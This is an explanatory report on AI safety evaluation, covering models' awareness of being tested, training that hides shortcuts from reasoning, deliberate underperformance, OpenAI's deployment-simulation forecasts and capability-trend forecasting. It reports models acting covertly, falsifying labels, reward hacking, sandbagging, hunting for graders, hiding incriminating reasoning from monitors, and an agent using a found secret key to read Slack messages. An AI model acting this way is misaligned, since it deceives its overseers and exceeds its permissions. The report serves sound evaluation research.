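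Thinking about being tested made o3 behave better, but it still acted covertly in many cases where it suspected a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo Research's findings, Hobbhahn (2025) guessed that the effect was only partial because the model may have had other considerations in mind, or may have remained aware of the test after researchers deleted its words about it.

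Anthropic tried changing the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Certain patterns of activity had become stronger during the model's alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When Anthropic suppressed some of these patterns, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Similar experiments on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also somewhat increased certain kinds of misbehaviour. The cause is uncertain, because a model that is worse at noticing fakes might also be more gullible, and some of the extra misbehaviour could come from that rather than from a belief that nobody was watching.

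Test awareness does not always make a model look safer. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports that raising and lowering awareness inside several open models significantly affected their safety, in ways that differed between models. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a draft by an independent researcher, describes one experiment in which models were told that safety researchers were about to review their responses. This made Claude Opus 4.7 about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while the Chinese model qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse them. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning.

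The difference may depend on how a model interprets the purpose of the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, another model in the same family. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 points higher when it interpreted a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than as a test of its limits. A model that treats a test as a harmless demonstration of its skills could therefore look more dangerous than it would be in real use.

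According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues edited the reasoning of open-weight models to add or remove statements that they were being tested, and saw at most small effects on their answers. This need not contradict the o3 result, because the models were different and editing a model's words may do little if its behaviour does not depend on them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that a model's ability to recognise a test varies independently of its tendency to act on that recognition. Evaluators who know that a model can recognise tests therefore still have to find out how it behaves when it does.

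### Apollo Research's findings in 2026

Several developers give Apollo Research access to their models before release for testing. *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo's running summary of its work, includes results for 2026 that show how models' awareness of being tested has complicated these tests.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment |
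| GPT-5.3-Codex | February | Near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March | Low rates of covert deception, deliberate underperformance and sabotage |
| GPT-5.5 | April | No evidence of substantially higher risk than the models used for comparison |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | May | The highest rate of evaluation awareness observed up to then |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | No evidence of substantially higher risk than the models used for comparison |
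| GPT-6 Astra | September | Falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but mentioned tests in 41–51% of samples |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Much less misbehaviour than its predecessors, but many more mentions of tests |

The first row has no assessment because, according to Heidari and colleagues, the model mentioned tests so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Apollo Research reported its results for GPT-6 Astra but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model showed high awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

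A rough calculation suggests that the test recognition Astra mentioned does not explain its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose Astra mentioned tests in 51% of the runs in which it could falsify labels, and behaved well in all of those only because it had recognised a test. If the other 49% showed its ordinary behaviour, its true rate of falsification would be 0.17% ÷ 0.49, or about 0.35%, which is still about a hundredth of Sol's rate. Astra could be as bad as Sol only if it had also recognised nearly all the remaining runs as tests without saying so, which its written reasoning alone cannot rule out.

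When asked whether it was in a test, Gemini 4 Argon used its reasoning to greet the evaluators reading it and to write about being honest there as well as in its answer. Evaluators read a model's reasoning for evidence that wasn't written for them, so reasoning addressed to them is less useful. Argon also scored close to the maximum on tests of its ability to carry out sabotage, so these tests could no longer measure the full extent of that ability.

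### When training hides a problem

Models can become more aware of being tested during ordinary training. Hobbhahn describes a large run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, in which the model's stated awareness of tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. The later version of the model regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. In the joint project with OpenAI, researchers trained o3 against covert behaviour and removed examples that mentioned tests from the training data, but awareness still rose. Hobbhahn worried that any attempt to fix the problem might hide this awareness without reducing it.

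*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a high mark without doing the task as intended. The model could avoid the penalty either by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows that the model came to mention its shortcuts less. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. The model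 still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained informative, though less so than before.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grading process had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Wentworth predicted this would happen when developers train against the problems they can see. The experiment was small and not part of training a production model, so the size of the effect may be different in a full-scale run.

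Google avoids the problem by not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can't avoid penalising bad behaviour in the same way, because changing behaviour is the purpose of training. A model that learned to behave well only where it expected a grader to look could pass the same tests as one that had stopped misbehaving. Apollo Research investigated this possibility in July 2026, after visible misbehaviour had fallen in leading models. It found that the reinforcement learning used on production models made them more inclined to do whatever they thought would earn a reward.

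Some models can also control what appears in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

### Deliberate underperformance

Most of these experiments concern whether a model chooses to misbehave. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, whether or not it recognised the test. The worry is therefore that a model might fail on purpose.

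There is less evidence that models deliberately underperform on tests than that they behave better when observed. Apollo Research found low rates of deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.4, comparable to those in the two models before it. In 2025 it had found evidence of the behaviour in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in o3 and o4-mini when underperforming helped them pursue their goals. So models can deliberately underperform, even though, as Christiano argued, training them to succeed works against it.

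*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports experiments in which telling models about an evaluation made them less likely to distort information or take risky actions, but also shifted them slightly towards underperformance. On a capability test, the same caution could produce a score that is too low, even though the first two results alone would suggest that the models had become safer.

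Low rates may also mean that evaluators missed some cases, as the investigators did in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game. The chemical and biological tests in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon now include a section on awareness and deliberate underperformance.

### Making recognition matter less

One response is to make tests more convincing. Apollo Research now devotes a distinct phase of its work on each test to this. Realism isn't always enough, because models are often wrong about the world. Hobbhahn describes a test for OpenAI's o4-mini that involved the model's successor. The model rejected the idea that anything called o4 or o5 existed, and kept answering that the next model had to be GPT-5. The evaluators had to change the whole set-up before the model treated the situation as plausible.

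Simpler changes may also make models less aware that they are being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that the plausibility of the task affected awareness more than the realism of the scenario, and that removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Developers can also replay real conversations, as OpenAI has done, partly to make tests harder to recognise. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model an opportunity to sabotage something important, so evaluators testing for sabotage still have to invent convincing opportunities.

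Another response is to accept that the model may recognise the test and try to suppress that recognition by adjusting the model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then used this method to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. Because they had created the difference themselves, they could check that the method worked. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* points out that the method requires access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

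Apollo Research argues that developers should give outside evaluators the same access as their own staff. This would include the model's unedited reasoning and internal activity, permission to train the model further, and any tools for suppressing its awareness of being tested. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it has an interest in the outcome. But its experiment with o3 required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary access does not allow.

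With these tools, evaluators could run the same test several times, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested more strongly each time. If misbehaviour stayed rare throughout, a clean result would be more convincing. If it rose, the original result was probably due in part to the model recognising the test. Before drawing that conclusion, evaluators would have to check that the suppression had not made the model more gullible or damaged it in some other way.

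## Predictions of model behaviour checked after release

Even a model that never recognised a test could behave differently in use, because developers choose many test prompts for their difficulty. The results therefore don't measure how often a fault will occur in ordinary conversations. A developer can check how well its testing predicts real behaviour by forecasting the rate of each fault before release and measuring it afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

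### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation, the replaying of past conversations with an unreleased model, has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
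4. The researchers freeze the list of faults and the instructions for the AI grader that detects each one. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the actual rates with the forecasts.

To forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave, for example, the model is given a user's conversation with GPT-5.2 up to the latest question and answers it in GPT-5.2's place. Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply per conversation, because simulating several did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

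The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 faults it tracked, eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

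### Calculator hacking and the search for new faults

OpenAI knows of one significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that appeared in ChatGPT during this period, and calls it calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) classes this as reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut to a high score in training.

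Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, without anyone having to imagine the fault first. But they already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common. They describe its detection as limited evidence that the audit would find other faults.

They also audited about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. To estimate how common a new kind would have to be for the audit to catch it reliably, they assumed that the audit always detects a kind that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one below 5%, each kind must have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A kind meets that limit if it appears at least about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, a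 rate of about 0.003%.

This limit is about seven times higher than the 3/*n* bound for a clean run of the same length, because an audit may need several examples to detect an unfamiliar pattern. A fault just below the limit could occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies. Known faults are easier to count, but OpenAI says even for these the method cannot be expected to measure rates below one in 200,000 messages.

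### How accurate the forecasts were

It may be enough for a release decision to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts from deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The test covers nine kinds of harmful content. There were 13 cases in which the rate of one of these kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 faults, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least that size.

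The comparison rests on only 13 cases. Three of the six that Challenging Prompts got wrong concerned extremist content. Its prompts had not elicited such content from any of the models, so it could not detect a change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven times. Nine of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released long before the researchers made these forecasts. In the four cases from GPT-5.4, the simulation was right every time and Challenging Prompts twice.

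Predicting the rates themselves is harder. Williams and colleagues made 60 such forecasts, one for each fault in each of three releases. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports that they were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some faults are always far more common than others. Based on the published rates, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.88 with its actual rates, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

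Williams and colleagues had therefore chosen a stricter main test in advance, comparing their forecasts with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The forecasts were better for 11 of the 20 faults but slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.66), so the test gave no evidence that simulation was the better method.

| Fault (rate per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
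|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most useful where behaviour changed. It was more accurate than assuming no change for eight of the 11 faults whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, including false claims about tools, which rose threefold. It was more accurate for only three of the nine faults with steadier rates. Developers don't know beforehand which rates will move, so they can't use the simulation for those faults and the old rates for the rest.

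The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which it predicted would almost disappear in GPT-5.4. Instead, it became three times as common, 21 times the predicted rate. The forecasts for five faults in GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could reassure a developer about a fault that is about to get worse.

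Williams and colleagues also did not finish their forecasting before release. They registered a first set of forecasts in March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison. The March forecasts beat neither the no-change assumption (*p* = 0.64) nor Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.13). The April forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.006), but the corrections weakened this result to *p* = 0.047. Williams and colleagues caution against treating the corrected result as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

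### Why some forecasts missed

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay does not reproduce the model's real working conditions. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's past conversations, using GPT-5.4 again to generate the responses. This kept the requests the same, so any remaining difference between the replayed and actual rates had to come from the replay or from chance.

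Most of the largest errors came from the replay, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a typical error of just 1.2-fold when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, but that check covered only harmful content, and the largest errors had been in other categories.

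Changes in what people ask may be harder to deal with. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. However, OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

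### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests. Many of the mistakes on real conversations were understandable, because the users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

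The researchers also looked for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of alignment tests. On every measure of awareness, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. In an actual forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation and may recognise the replay from the older model's writing style. The close match between replayed and real conversations may therefore be somewhat better than a developer would get before a release.

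### Replaying work done with tools

An agent's work is harder to replay than a conversation because it depends on files, programs and websites that have changed since. A single task can use them hundreds of times. The developer can't safely run the unreleased model on live systems, because it might leak information or damage something, which is the kind of harm the simulation is supposed to predict.

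Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this by having GPT-5.5 redo about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to GPT-5.4. A language model judge then compared the real and simulated versions of each task and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistakenly picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time.

The researchers then gave the model that imitated the tools a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With these, the simulation fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected if the judge were guessing. This doesn't prove that the simulation would also fool the model doing the task, especially if that model is more capable than the judge.

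OpenAI later used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, apparently without permission.

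The measured improvement may overstate the real one. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. This does not seem to explain the difference, because Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model showed such awareness. More troublingly, the monitor may have missed more of what Astra did. It relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning, so missing information there matters more for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work.

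### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of the conversations with each of three newer models. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have less of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

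*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat, a public set of conversations, as it had in real use. People had written the WildChat messages at least a year before the model existed. Prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely connected with using tools and carrying out long tasks as for the other faults, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two messages from the user.

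Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Both methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when more is at stake. Sheahan and Carroll think it could also mean that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common, minor faults. They had no private conversations from the other developers to check the ranking against, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

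### What past conversations leave out

Past conversations contain few requests for things that only the new model can do, and replaying more of them will not fix this. Williams and colleagues checked forecasts only for successive models in one series, released within about seven months. They caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do, which is when a developer would most need a warning.

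The simulation also differs from a dangerous-capability evaluation in that it measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. It could show how often a model agrees to help with violent crime, but not whether its help would work. A random sample of past conversations will also include few from determined attackers. OpenAI therefore calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing and targeted work on rare risks.

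Many of the faults are also hard to detect without reading the model's reasoning. A grader who sees only the answer can't tell an honest mistake from a deliberate falsehood. If future models write down less of their reasoning or learn to disguise it, the forecast and the count after release could both miss the same deception, and their agreement would make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

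Deployment simulation still depends on learning from releases, because it needs conversations from an earlier release and a later release to check its forecasts. For example, the error in the calculator hacking forecast was found only because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and counted the cases. The method can spare users some of the failures that developers would otherwise learn from, and it seems well suited to faults like GPT-4o's flattery, which show up in ordinary conversations. If a failure would be so severe that nobody could learn from it, developers could not safely check the forecast by releasing the model.

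OpenAI has made the method a regular part of its releases. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company used the forecasts mainly to check for worrying increases, which it would have investigated further. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful responses about mental health would fall by about as much. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the risk and released the model.

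A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argues that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by the time it released GPT-5.6 it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour. It said it would prioritise such comparisons in future system cards.

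## Capability trends and forecasts: whether warning comes before danger

Deployment simulation predicts how a finished model will behave, but safeguards against a dangerous ability can take longer to build than the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers therefore also want to know how soon a future model will have that ability. They look for precursor capabilities and hope that the danger is still far enough away to leave time for safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart thought nobody could justify that hope in 2024. Developers and forecasters have since collected two more years of measurements and predictions, which give some idea of how much warning to expect.

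### How much warning a precursor gives

If progress is steady, then

warning time = (danger level − precursor level) / rate of progress.

The precursor appears early enough only if this is longer than the time needed to prepare safeguards.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's estimates, METR first found that the horizon doubled every seven months, but for models released in 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every 3.5 months.

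As an invented example, suppose a hacking agent becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 64 hours, and a developer treats a four-hour horizon as the precursor. The horizon has to double four times in between, which takes 28 months at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one. If the safeguards take 18 months to build, the developer finishes ten months early in the first case and four months late in the second.

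The usable warning is shorter than this. A developer that tests every three months may not notice the precursor for three months. If poor elicitation makes the horizon look half as long as it is, the developer loses a further doubling time, which is 3.5 months at the faster rate. Together, these delays would leave 7.5 of the 14 months. The danger may also begin before the model is released.

Progress may also speed up during the warning period. If the rate of progress grows exponentially at *g* per month, a warning that would last *T* months at today's rate lasts only ln(1 + *gT*)/*g* months. If the rate doubles every year, *g* is about 0.058, and the 14-month warning shrinks to about ten months.

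A developer can get more time by choosing an earlier precursor, though this causes more false alarms, or by building safeguards before any alarm. It could also slow down, as some AI companies have begun to propose.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The calculation assumes a gap between the precursor and the danger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they had about 13 billion weights. The paper called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

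Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often caused the jump. If an answer has ten parts, the model gets each part right with probability *p*, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, scores improved smoothly instead of jumping. They also found that over 92% of the apparently emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods.

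Evaluators who record partial progress can therefore see *p* rise while the score is still near zero. But the jump matters in practice even if it comes from the scoring. An attack that needs ten steps fails if any one of them goes wrong, so its chance of success is also *p*¹⁰, and a modest improvement in the model can make a hopeless attack practical. Evaluators would get little warning if they counted only completed attacks, and more if they measured the steps, provided they had identified the right steps and knew roughly what value of *p* would be dangerous.

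### What training loss predicts

Pretraining loss is arguably the smoothest measure. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training, so lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

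In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for its own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster extending the old trend in January 2026 would have expected a fall in loss that takes one year at the new rate to take about seven.

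The new rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord worried the shape of the curve came from how OpenAI measured loss, and that OpenAI acknowledged its held-out sample was small. Mowshowitz thinks a measurement artefact is possible but unlikely.

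Even if the measurements are right, loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. In an example from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but overall capability scores of 127 and 149, so someone tracking only loss would have had no warning of the increase.

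In 2026, by contrast, loss started falling much faster, but two indices of overall capability stayed on trend. METR suggested that this might be because models differ in how well they use additional output, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is the main obstacle to using loss for early warning. A developer who could forecast next year's loss perfectly would know the formula's rate of progress but not its danger level, because nobody knows what loss a model must reach before it can help to design a pathogen.

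### How forecasts compared with outcomes

People can also forecast abilities directly. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of results with forecasts, including Todd's own from an August 2025 forecasting panel. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

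| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
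| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected models to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but they reached about that level more than three years earlier. If FrontierMath had tested a dangerous ability, a developer relying on this forecast would have had over three years less to prepare than it expected. Todd was also more optimistic about AI than most of the panel.

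Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also misjudged low scores. When ability grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial but is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Evaluators could make the same mistake with a precursor by dismissing a score of 4% as negligible.

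The forecasts erred in different directions. Todd found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic about speed. Readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, was also too fast on most measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its creators, put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later put it at about 75%. A developer that had planned its safeguards around either set of predictions would have been ready early.

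Todd scored only five of the panel forecasts, and three of those fell within Todd's stated range of uncertainty. The other two were much too low, and both were for tests with answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models intensively on such problems by rewarding correct answers. A computer can also check whether a hack succeeded, so forecasts of hacking ability may well be too low for the same reason. The record provides less evidence about laboratory biology, where checking an answer can take weeks.

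Even people who measure AI capabilities professionally have had to revise their forecasts quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member describes having predicted that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By February, METR already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The staff member then raised the guess to over 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to check it.

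### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test becomes saturated when models can do nearly all of its tasks. After that, large and small improvements produce almost the same score, so the test no longer gives warning.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of completing a task from the time the task takes a human expert. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. If an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its time horizon is longer than any task METR has tested, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve rather than on observed failures. In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

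The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The four doublings in the earlier example might not take equal amounts of time, which makes the warning time harder to calculate even before the test saturates.

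Harder tasks are slow to build and harder to score, and people need days or weeks to complete them to provide a human baseline. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take human experts weeks, but some apparent successes on long tasks came from agents hacking the evaluation or otherwise cheating. A developer that missed the cheating would overestimate its model's capabilities.

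In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update called *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and warned that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. Models did worse when the work needed judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

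Some dangers may be further off than extrapolations from test results suggest, because ordinary work is messier than test problems. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's observed lengths and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong reason to expect extra time before AI can run a long, messy project on its own, but a weaker reason to expect it for hacking, since breaking into a computer is much more like a test problem.

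Hacking tests are also limited by the number of tokens evaluators let a model use. Some of the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested in 2026 were still improving when their tokens ran out, so even a developer that adds harder targets could underestimate a model by stopping each run too soon.

Claude Mythos 5.1 has already cleared most of the bars in Anthropic's biology tests. A far more capable successor would clear the same bars, so they can't show how much better it is. Evaluators then have to rely mostly on the opinion of specialists, who can notice a sudden improvement only once the model exists. This supports Mowshowitz's doubt in November 2026 that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance. Tests with higher bars would help if evaluators could say what a model must be able to do shortly before it can replace a world-leading specialist.

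### Steady trends that change speed

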